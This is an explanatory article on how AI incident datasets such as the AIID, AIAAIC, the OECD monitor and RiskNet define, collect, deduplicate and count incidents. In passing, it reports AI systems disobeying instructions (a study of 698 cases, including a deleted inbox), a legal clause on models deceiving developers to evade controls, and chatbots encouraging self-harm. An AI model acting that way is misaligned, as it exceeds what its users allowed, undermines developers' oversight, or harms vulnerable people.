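# Datasets of AI Incidents and Misuse: How Researchers Build Them and What They Can Show

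## What AI incident datasets are and where they came from

An AI incident dataset is a structured collection of events in which an AI system contributed, or allegedly contributed, to harm. Its makers gather published documents, group those that describe the same event, and write an entry for each event with fields that readers can search and count. The main public collections date from 2019 onwards. Researchers use them to study how AI systems fail, and companies can look up what went wrong with products similar to those they are about to launch. Policymakers and journalists cite them, often to argue that some kind of harm is growing.

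### From a news report to a record

On 2 September 2026, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported that prosecutors in Taipei had indicted 57 people over a romance scam. The prosecutors allege that the group used voice cloning to take at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 people. By mid-November, the article had been attached to Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the best-known public collections of AI incidents.

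The article is a *report*, meaning one document about an event. Incident 1824 is a *record*, meaning one entry in the dataset, and more reports can be added to it later, for instance when a court gives its verdict. The dataset's *counting unit* is what each record stands for. In the AIID the unit is an event, so a scheme with 20,000 alleged victims adds one to the total. So does Incident 1825, in which a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November and nobody was injured. A dataset that counted alleged victims would have added 20,000 records for the scheme and none for the bus crash.

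The editors put the word "allegedly" in the title of Incident 1824, following the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), under which editors record publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm without judging every factual claim themselves. The scam began in 2022, the press reported it in September 2026, and the database added the article about ten weeks later, so a chart of incidents per year could count it in either 2022 or 2026. Such gaps are common. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled three collections and found a median of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date under which a database lists it, among cases where both dates were known.

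The basic fields are meant to be uncontroversial. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the AIID, lists title, source, author, submitter, publication date, incident date and incident number. Other groups add interpretation separately by attaching *taxonomies*, which are sets of categories with rules for applying them. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' rules, for example, a romance scam with cloned voices belongs to fraud and targeted manipulation, a branch of *misuse*, which is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or deceive.

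Most incidents have more than one report. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 5,499 reports for 1,366 distinct incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of March 2026, or about four each.

McGregor saw a use in keeping multiple reports on the same incident. In 2020, Incident 3 contained 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, and their writers disagreed about how much to blame the technology and how much to blame the people. Keeping all the reports preserves that disagreement, and the extra wording makes the incident easier to find by search.

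### The models: aviation and software security

McGregor took the idea from two older systems. Aviation separates an accident, with substantial damage or loss of life, from an incident, in which the risk of an accident rises sharply. For example, a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns them. AI collections mostly use "incident" for the harmful event itself, and differ over whether near misses count. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) describes the American institutions behind the aviation records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) rigorously investigates each case in its database. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants and mechanics, and held more than a million of them by 2022. Turri and Dzombak think confidentiality is one reason so many people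 take part. McGregor partly credits this habit of self-examination for an 81-fold fall in air fatalities per passenger mile since 1970.

The other model is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), a catalogue of publicly disclosed weaknesses in software, which had 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. A CVE entry describes a flaw that may never have hurt anyone, so it differs from an incident, but McGregor borrowed the list's numbering. With a fixed identifier, anyone can refer to a flaw without confusion, and other organisations can add information about it, as the makers of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System did with their severity scores. The AIID likewise gave each incident a number and left the taxonomies to others. At first its incidents had no titles, because accounts of an event change as people learn more, and McGregor expected that the companies and non-profits behind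 the project would struggle to agree on wording.

The AIID could copy the numbering but not the mandatory reporting that supplies the aviation databases. US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents and accidents. The AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* notes that no such duty existed for AI, so the collection depends on events notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Some reporting duties have appeared since. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but to the authorities, not the public. Voluntary disclosure adds little. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to companies' securities filings, the companies themselves reported fewer than 2%.

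AI also lacks reporters with the inside knowledge that aviation's have. A mechanic who files with ASRS works on the aircraft and knows the trade's vocabulary, while a journalist covering a chatbot or a fraud-detection system usually sees its effects from outside. Turri and Dzombak therefore distinguish the observable features of a failure from its underlying causes, and argue that finding the causes may require information on inputs, training data or the model's internal parameters. AI has no standing investigator to collect that information. To address this, slides from Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) propose a mandatory repository under federal oversight, which could gather first-hand reports for investigation.

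Even that would not put AI in the same position as aviation. Aircraft of one type share physical parts, so investigators who find a faulty part in one wreck know to check the rest of the fleet. Turri and Dzombak observe that AI failures have so far tended to be specific to a system and its setting. Data from official sources can also be biased. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines 279,485 aviation occurrences from public authorities, and its documentation describes them as a biased sample, unsuitable for estimating rates without outside figures on how much flying took place.

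### The main general collections

The oldest of the four main collections is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began that June as a private project on reputational risk and later became a public resource independent of government and industry. Its editors compile entries by hand from public sources and include controversies as well as harmful events. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, used its entries.

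The AIID followed in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports. Its first host was the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and non-profits. The Partnership's *When AI Systems Fail* credits Catherine Olsson, Roman Yampolskiy, Patrick Hall and Pownall, among others, with the informal lists that seeded the database, so the two collections overlapped from the start. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which was set up for the purpose, now runs the AIID. Most of the material is press coverage submitted by contributors.

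An expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, develops the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. AIM was running by 2024. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws its articles from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Large language models have sorted the articles since November 2024. AIM also includes *hazards*, events that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not yet caused harm.

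The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and relabels them by type of risk, cause and severity, so the two datasets are not independent evidence of a trend. The tracker belongs to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and Arcola AI runs the language-model pipeline that reads the reports and assigns the labels. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) traces the classification tool to work by Mylius and Bernardi in 2024. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analysed the tracker's data of 10 June 2026, the largest category was malicious actors, with 567 incidents, compared with 314 for system failures and limitations.

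| Collection | What one entry is | Latest size | Date | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An incident, with its reports | Numbers up to 1828 | November 2026 | AI Incident Database |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | 1,478 entries used | March 2026 | *When AI Fails, What's Next?* |
| AIM | An incident or hazard | About 19,533 | December 2026 | OECD |
| MIT tracker | An AIID incident, relabelled | 1,498 | June 2026 | *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* |

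AIM's total is more than ten times the AIID's, but the two totals are not comparable measures of harm because AIM's includes hazards, where the harm has not happened. In the spring of 2026, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, so hazards made up more than a third of the entries. One hazard listed on 1 December 2026 is an announcement by Nvidia and SpaceX of plans to put a data centre into orbit. Allmendinger and colleagues took the three independent collections as they stood in early September, removed AIM entries where no harm had occurred, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM.

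A jump in the number of recorded incidents can also reflect editors working through a backlog. The AIID added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026), one of its editors, explains that some of them came from older reporting, including a concentrated batch from Kosovo.

### Why researchers build smaller collections

Thousands of incidents are already on file, but academics keep starting new datasets, often because the field they need is empty in the existing ones. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the AIID then held over 750 incidents, of which 188, about a quarter, had labels under the taxonomy that covers technical causes of failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) addresses a similar gap. It covers failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking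 actions, and its fields on how the agent failed are compulsory. The nearest equivalents in the AIID are optional, and AIM, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker have no explicit ones.

Another reason is that one translation system or chatbot can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way, and a general database cannot give each of them an entry. Paeth and colleagues see room here for specialists who focus on one type of case and bring expertise to it. Their example is the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which covers synthetic media about politics and public discourse.

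Other researchers need to join incidents to outside data. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to find out whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. They started with 9,001 incidents and dropped 6,771 because no company involved files with the SEC, and another 329 because they lacked a filing before or after the event. In half of the remaining 1,901, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the incident. The matching also changed the mix of incidents. Malicious use fell from 43% of the cases to 8%, largely because many such incidents have no named company, while system safety failures rose from 13% to 30%. The resulting dataset is good evidence about companies that file in the United States but would be a poor guide to AI incidents in general, and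 most small collections involve a similar trade-off.

### Precision, recall and kappa

Two measures describe how well a filter, whether a person or a program, selects items for an AI incident dataset. *Precision* is the share of kept items that belong in the dataset. *Recall* is the share of items belonging in the dataset that the filter keeps.

AIM's pipeline analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps a few dozen at most. Suppose that on one day 20 of the 1,000 belong, and that a filter keeps 25, of which 15 belong. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Accuracy would be useless here, because a filter that rejected everything would be right about 980 of the 1,000 events but have a recall of zero. Recall is harder to measure than precision, since someone has to read through rejected items to find what the filter missed. It also usually matters more at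 an early stage, because a later reader can remove a wrong inclusion but will never see a wrong rejection. Recall measured this way covers only the items that reached the filter, so it doesn't count events that no newspaper reported.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two coders, the people or language models who label records, after subtracting what chance would produce. Say two coders mark 100 records "yes" or "no". Both say "no" on 85 and both say "yes" on 5, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90%, which sounds excellent. But each coder said "no" 90 times and "yes" 10 times, and two coders handing out labels at random in those proportions would both say "no" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the records and both say "yes" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone gives 82%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

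κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives the customary scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Kappa is lower in the example because "yes" is rare. If the coders had agreed on 45 "yes" and 45 "no" and disagreed on the same 10, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.80. Since most labels of interest in incident data are rare, percentage agreement alone is not very informative. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two coders who misread a rule in the same way will agree perfectly.

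## Deciding what counts as a case and what proof it needs

Researchers need a written rule for what belongs in a dataset before they can measure precision, recall or agreement between coders. The rules differ between the main collections, so the same event can be an incident in one, a hazard in another and absent from a third.

### Three definitions

The AIID includes "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment if an AI system "is implicated". Some events that hurt nobody therefore count as full incidents.

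The OECD defines an AI *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It classifies an event as a *hazard* if such harm could plausibly follow but has not.

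AIAAIC's scope is wider still, and includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and that amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm. The version quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) ends at "crisis" and omits harm. An event must become public to count, which fits the project's origins in reputational risk. AIAAIC listed 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

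The table below applies the three rules to sample events. Most of the AIID verdicts follow examples in its editors' guide and in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). The verdicts in the other two columns are interpretations of the rules' published wording, and a reasonable editor could dispute several of them.

| Event | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
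| A self-driving car damages a wall | Incident | Incident | Incident, if it becomes public |
| A bank employee stops a victim from paying a scammer who cloned a voice | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Incident, if it becomes public |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually not near harm | Arguably a hazard | Doubtful |
| Researchers alter street signs and fool an image classifier | Issue | Arguably a hazard | Doubtful as an incident |
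| Developers in China announce an AI "prosecutor" | Issue | Hazard | Probably a controversy |
| A company exaggerates what its AI product can do | Outside, unless a specific harm follows | Outside, unless harm follows or plausibly could | Within scope |
| A chatbot service goes down for thousands of users | Outside, unless it has serious effects | Outside, unless it disrupts something critical | Arguably a disruption |

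### Harm that happened and harm that could

The AIID counts an event as a near harm if an AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something independent of the system stopped it. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot qualifies, but the robot's own safeguard working as designed usually does not. This rule keeps the routine operation of safety features out of the database, so researchers can't use the near-harm records to learn how often those features were needed. One early near-harm record, Incident 8, concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

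Legislators have set different thresholds for what counts as an incident. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes. But as Sidhu and colleagues point out, one clause covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Even if all the reports filed under the two laws became public, a researcher could not simply add them together.

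The AIID at first had no category for potential harms, and by 2022 its review queue held a backlog of reports that did not meet its criteria. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the *issue*, an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Their example of a hard case was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The AIID had received at least nine reports about it, but none documented a misidentification. An editor could decide that the system harms people's privacy simply by existing. But Palestinians might argue that the checkpoint's human operators would still cause harm if the system were removed, in which case the AI might not have made enough difference to the harm for it to count as an incident. Editors can keep the reports as issues without deciding whether they describe an incident.

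McGregor and colleagues also hoped that a lower tier would encourage companies to disclose first and argue about classification later. Paeth and colleagues expect the OECD's term "hazard" to prevail over "issue" and plan to align the two definitions. They don't yet match exactly, because the words "or be detected" in the definition of "issue" allow it to include harm that has already happened but gone unnoticed.

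Builders can collect both real incidents and researchers' demonstrations as long as they mark which is which. The Agent Incident Registry (2026) records whether a real party suffered consequences or a researcher showed that one could. It argues that once a list mixes the two, "the counts mean nothing", which is true of a combined total. Readers can still count each kind separately if every record has this field filled in.

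### Whether the AI caused it, and whether anyone meant it

AI can be present in a harmful event without having contributed to the harm. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Suppose a company collects employees' data to train an AI model and leaks the data through badly set access controls. The AIID excludes this case because the data was collected for AI, but AI had no part in the leak. The OECD's wording might include it, since *developing* an AI system indirectly led to a breach of privacy.

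The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University whose harm taxonomy the AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts, applies a stricter test. According to the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*, CSET requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour, and some AIID incidents do not meet this requirement.

The AIID's question is counterfactual, so sometimes nobody can answer it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and nobody knows how many of those families they would have accused without it. Paeth and colleagues accept that such uncertainty is permanent and look for ways to record it. In one of the AIID's taxonomies, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, annotators mark each technical label as "known" or "potential" and record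 the passage from the report and their reasoning.

Datasets need a separate field for intent. The AIID and the OECD both include deliberate harm, whereas the older term "AI accident" nominally excludes it. A deepfake generator used in a scam may have worked as its makers intended, so a researcher studying technical failures would have nothing to label. Other cases involve both deliberate misuse and a flaw in the system. For example, if an attacker gets a support chatbot to hand over control of an account, the attacker acted deliberately, but the chatbot also had permissions it should not have had.

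### What one record stands for

Researchers who count incidents need rules for where each one ends. In the AIID, a later lawsuit, recall or apology belongs to the original incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an inquiry months later, the AIID adds the regulator's notice to the same record as another report. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that AIM is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. A case that returns to the news with each court hearing could therefore be one incident in the AIID and several in AIM.

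McGregor and colleagues proposed recording repeated failures, such as a checkpoint system misidentifying 500 people, as *variants* of a known incident. A variant involves the same system as the known incident, with the same causes and similar harms. It would be numbered under that incident, so AIID:100.3 would be variant 3 of Incident 100. If the system behind either event is unknown, editors now generally link the two as related incidents instead. They may also give a repeat its own incident number if filing it as a variant would hide a distinct actor, place or official response. Whether a repeated failure increases the incident count therefore depends partly on an editor's judgement.

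AIID editors may keep one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single deepfake within it, if the deepfake has its own documented date, target or consequence. Both records help people searching the database, but anyone adding up incidents needs to check the links between related records to avoid counting the same events twice.

A dataset of events can still support some claims about victims if it has a field for the number of people harmed, but that field also needs a rule for whom to count. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, illustrate this with AIID Incident 2, in which a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. The headline of one attached article reports that 54 workers were treated, while another reports that 24 were sent to hospital. The figures are consistent, because the second article also mentions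 54 workers in all, but a coder told only to enter "number injured" could justify either one.

### Composite stories

In March 2026, news outlets covered a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that had gathered 698 cases of AI systems acting against instructions. AIM has a single entry for the coverage, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The 698 cases therefore add one to a count of AIM incidents, as a single deleted inbox would.

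The entry also shows that the label of a composite story can vary between articles about the same study. AIM's language model classified 14 of the entry's 15 articles as describing an incident, on the grounds that the harms were real, and the other as a hazard, because "no direct harm has been reported". AIM gives each event the most common label among its articles, so the entry is an incident.

Composite stories can inflate a count as well. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, researchers searched for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They used a language model to estimate how many harms each AIID record represented, since one record can cover many cases. They found two matching records and two harms for 2024, and 12 records and between 10,014 and 110,025 harms for 2025. Almost the entire increase came from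 two composite stories, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. In AIM, the number of matching US records rose from eight to 77. After removing composite stories and duplicates, the researchers had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

Current AIID rules classify studies that report only a pattern as issues. A dataset builder can also use each composite story as a lead, look for the individual cases behind it, and add those that meet the dataset's standard. If the cases can't be found, the story can stay in the collection with a flag that excludes it from every count. Without the flag, the dataset could count a case twice if it already has its own record, even when the total looks reasonable.

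### How much proof to ask for

The loosest standard requires only a published allegation. The OECD does not independently verify the news articles behind AIM. The AIID's editors need at least one source that clearly supports the essential event. They prefer primary public documents, such as court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures, followed by independent reporting and then specialist or local sources. They accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence. They can omit "allegedly" from an incident's title once a court has formally found a violation, but they keep it when a case is settled without an admission of wrongdoing.

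The Agent Incident Registry's *Submit an incident* (2026) sets a stricter rule. Its curators must have fetched at least one source themselves, and the record must include a word-for-word quotation from it that confirms the report. The registry quarantines reports that fail and leaves them out of its count. The rule guards well against dead links, misremembered details and sources made up by a language model, but it does not establish that the source is right. A company's account of its own failure, for instance, may be reliable about what the company did next but self-serving about who was to blame.

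An official finding is stronger still, because a court or regulator has normally examined the evidence and heard the other side. A dataset limited to findings would be much safer to cite against a named company. It would also be small, slow to include new cases, and weighted towards the countries and industries where somebody investigates. Harm to people who cannot afford a lawyer would mostly be missing. Looser rules record new kinds of harm early and cover more of the world, but also admit some allegations that later prove unfounded.

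Most builders will do better to admit cases at a fairly low level of proof, record the level for each case, and publish a separate count for each level. Otherwise, readers may mistake the total for a count of confirmed harms. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) uses 202 privacy and ethics cases from AIAAIC, which include confirmed harms but also risks that governments were investigating or the public was criticising. That mix suits the paper's aim of building a taxonomy broad enough to help prevent future incidents, but it means the paper can't be cited as evidence of "202 cases of harm".

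The AI's involvement needs its own proof, separate from proof of the harm. A video can ruin someone's reputation whether or not AI made it, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's output may not be enough to establish that it is AI-generated. They also forbid editors to infer a system's developer from its style or market share. Without that rule, editors would blame the best-known chatbot for some of its competitors' errors.

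### Uncertain dates and facts that nobody can recover

Some events in the AIID have no clear date. In the Dutch scandal, it is uncertain when the algorithm entered the decision process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The editors now use the first date they can establish from a ranked list: the harmful event; the first occurrence of harm, or the earliest event in a connected series; a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation; the first public report; and the publication of their main source. A dataset meant for studying trends should keep the event date and the report date in separate fields and note which rule supplied the event date. Otherwise, poorly documented incidents will be counted in later years than they happened.

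Harm to society as a whole can be hard to trace to individual victims. Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered direct harm, but the AIID indexed the incident because the harm might lie in the effect on public debate. Under the 2026 guide, editors should file a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue, so a similar report might be classified differently today.

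Facts can also be missing for different reasons. Sometimes a company knows which model it used but has not told anyone. In other cases, nobody recorded what the system did, or someone destroyed the logs. Mandatory reporting would help get companies to disclose what they know, but it could not recover records that were never made or no longer exist, so Paeth and colleagues expect gaps under any reporting regime. A codebook therefore needs an "unknown" value that analysts cannot mistake for "no".

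### Identifiers, corrections and snapshots

Records change after publication. If later evidence shows that a supposed deepfake was genuine, AIID editors may reclassify the record or remove it. They also merge duplicates and redirect the old number to the remaining record, so old citations still work. The Agent Incident Registry also redirects renamed records, and it never reuses an identifier. Reuse would be worse than a broken link, because a reader following an old citation would reach a different event without noticing.

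Counts can change even when no new incidents have occurred. Merging two spellings of a company's name in the AIID raises the number of incidents listed under the spelling that is kept. The OECD has been relabelling AIM's entries from before November 2024 with its newer method, so researchers who looked up the same past year at different times may have found different totals.

The remedy is a *snapshot*, a dated copy of the whole dataset that stays fixed while the live version changes. The AIID publishes snapshots for download. A researcher should give the snapshot's date, the version of the editorial rules and every filter applied, so that others can reproduce the count. Russo and colleagues, for example, state that they removed issues before counting 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. AIM is harder to work with, because the team that searched it for self-harm cases found no bulk download and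 had to combine batches of up to 100 results. Anyone who publishes a count from AIM should therefore save the underlying records on the day of the search.

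## Collecting news reports and merging them into incidents

After setting its inclusion rules, a team has to find reports and work out which ones describe the same event. People do most of this work for the AIID, and software does it for AIM. Both methods can miss an event or count it twice, but for different reasons.

### Submissions and editors: the AIID

The first researchers for the AI Incident Database (AIID) started from links to known cases. According to the database's account of this early collection, they searched Google for keywords taken from the links and read the promising results on the first three pages. They left out hypothetical and academic material and events that had caused no real harm.

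Anyone can now submit a report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each, and the other 934 were anonymous. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Some also run keyword searches and alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. Events that this fairly small group missed, or that never reached the news, are unlikely to be in the database.

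The submission form has fields for the source's web address, title, authors, publication date and full text. Software can fetch some of this from the page, but Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat the result as a draft and check it against the source. The copied text has to keep the source's wording because the original page may later change or disappear. Contributors enter the existing incident's number if they recognise the event, and leave that field blank if the event is new.

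An editor then looks for an existing record by searching for the companies, systems, places, court cases and distinctive phrases in the report. The guide warns editors who use AI tools not to conclude that an event is missing until they have searched for likely aliases and, where possible, checked a copy of the whole database. If the editor finds a match, they attach the report to it. Otherwise, they open a new incident, write a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fill in the date, developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems. In a Q&A on the AI Incident Database's website, one editor says that finding the first date of harm and the system's developer can take a long time.

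Editors add a report to an incident if it brings new facts, an official document or a different perspective, rather than trying to collect every article. The guide advises against adding articles that merely rewrite another outlet's story. The number of reports attached to an AIID incident is therefore a poor measure of its news coverage.

### A news feed and language models: AIM

Event Registry, the news service AIM uses, does the first round of merging. It groups articles about the same happening into an event and tags the event with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving car or facial recognition. AIM retrieves the events with AI-related tags. According to the OECD, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, then filters out events whose summaries seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the rest. The two models also classify the individual articles,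 and AIM drops an event if none of its articles describes an incident or hazard. For each remaining event, a third model, o3-mini, generates a title, summary and other details from three articles by different outlets, with priority given to the highest-ranked outlets in their countries.

To find duplicates, AIM turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares embeddings by *cosine similarity*, which is close to 1 for texts with very similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. AIM then picks the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one and asks o3-mini whether any of them describes the same incident.

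The pipeline runs daily on events that are one to four days old. Because AIM adds articles to an event only within a four-day window, a later lawsuit or ruling can appear as a new event. AIM can still match it to the original case by comparing summaries, but a summary of a ruling may not closely resemble a summary of the original harm.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that articles about an incident often appear months or even years later, so the window probably has a real effect on AIM's counts. It also argues that because so many harms go unreported, a database with some double counting is still likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That is plausible for totals, but comparisons are riskier because some incidents are duplicated more than others. Cases with trials, official inquiries or famous companies stay in the news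 longest, so they have the most chances to be counted more than once.

AIM also generates each summary when it adds the event, so the summary may omit facts that emerge later. The models it uses date from 2024 and early 2025. If the OECD replaces them, the same news reports could produce a different number of incidents.

The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for AIM's daily output of incidents and hazards, about 10 and about 30. AIM's total grew by about 5,000 between spring and December 2026, or more than 20 a day. This is closer to the higher figure, although the relabelling of old entries may have contributed to the growth.

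The page reports no precision or recall for the current pipeline. For the method AIM used before November 2024, the OECD's *Event Registry data* reports 89% precision and 90% recall. That method looked for sentences connecting two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot, in an AI incident. However, 245 of the 339 test examples (72%) were real incidents. Real incidents are rare in a news feed, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many errors there. On the other hand, the developers deliberately chose test sentences that resembled incidents, which made the test harder. The 89% is therefore a poor guide to what share of AIM's older entries were correct.

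### RiskNet's sources and filters

AIM depends on another organisation to gather and group the news. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does both, and reports tests of most of its steps. The pipeline starts with 683 million source records, mainly news articles, and also uses articles from a commercial feed. Of all these, 5.35 million concern AI, 777,100 concern AI risks, and 264,776 describe a specific event. The pipeline merges that last group into 54,386 incidents.

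| Source | Starting records | About AI | About AI risk | About a specific event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl News (English) | 674 million | 2.30 million | 390,000 | 80,200 |
| China News (commercial feed) | Not given | 2.98 million | 369,000 | 177,000 |
| OpenNewsArchive (Chinese) | 8.8 million | 65,600 | 7,900 | 1,400 |
| AIID and AIAAIC | 9,500 | Not filtered | 8,600 | 6,100 |
| Chinese trending topics and news sites | 340,000 | 4,480 | 1,590 | None |

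The figure of 683 million gives a misleading picture of the dataset. China News supplies about two thirds of the reports on specific events, but the vendor had already selected these articles as AI-related negative news, and the 683 million does not include whatever the vendor searched to find them. Much of what RiskNet can contain therefore depends on what the vendor counts as negative news. The China News feed also starts in October 2023, while Common Crawl starts in 2022, so RiskNet would show more incidents from late 2023 onwards even if the actual number had stayed the same.

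RiskNet runs the other large archives through a keyword filter. It extracts the main keywords from each article and keeps the article if at least one is on a list of more than 100 AI terms. This early step favours recall over precision, but it can still drop articles that mention AI only in passing. A long story about wrongful benefit cuts might mention the algorithm responsible only once, near the end.

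Zhang and colleagues tested the keyword filter on 9,561 articles from the AIID and AIAAIC, and it kept 9,138, a recall of 96%. Contributors and editors had collected those articles because they recognised that AI was involved, so most of the articles probably use obvious AI vocabulary. The test does not measure how well the filter catches reports of events that both databases missed, and finding such events is a large part of the reason to search 683 million records. In normal operation, RiskNet takes in AIID and AIAAIC articles directly, without filtering them.

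Next, RiskNet uses a large language model to check whether each article concerns an AI risk and to extract details into fixed fields. An article counts as a report on a specific event only if it identifies an actor, a type of incident and an AI system, and gives either a time or a place. Opinion pieces, policy news and general warnings are set aside as discussion. The 54,386 incidents include some in which harm was only potential, and one of the extracted fields records this.

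To check the first decision, three people labelled 2,000 AI-related articles. The model found 97% of the articles about AI risk, and 95.5% of those it kept were relevant. It was less accurate at separating reports of specific events from discussion. In another sample of 2,000 articles, annotators found 193 reports on specific events. The model kept 163 articles, of which 147 were correct (a precision of 0.90), and missed 46 (a recall of 0.76). The published figures imply that it classified at least 34 of those 46 as discussion, so in most of these cases it correctly identified the AI risk but not the specific event.

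RiskNet's filter has a recall of 0.76, so it misses about a quarter of the relevant reports. It may miss a smaller share of events, because an event is lost only if the filter misses every report about it. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing an event is 24% when it has one report and less than one in a thousand when it has five. The filter therefore mostly removes events that only one or two outlets covered.

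The precision estimate of 0.90 may also be too high. The model classified about 8% of the test sample as reports on specific events, compared with 5% of RiskNet's AI-related articles. If such reports are rarer in the full collection than in the sample, false positives will make up a larger share of the articles the model keeps.

Zhang and colleagues also ran this screen on the 9,561 AIID and AIAAIC reports, which people had already judged worth including. Only 6,124 (64%) passed. Some of the rejected reports probably covered general controversies, which AIAAIC accepts, but others may have described a real harm without the details that RiskNet needs for matching.

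### Deciding whether two reports match

Comparing every pair of the 264,776 reports would take about 35 billion comparisons, so RiskNet first retrieves a short list of candidate matches for each report. It makes two embeddings of each report, one from the full text and one from extracted details such as the actor, the AI system, the cause and the result. The full text preserves the story, while the details leave out background that could make two articles on the same event look different. RiskNet retrieves the 150 most similar reports under each embedding, which gives each report 150 to 300 candidates, depending on how much the two lists overlap. This reduces the number of comparisons to at most 79 million.

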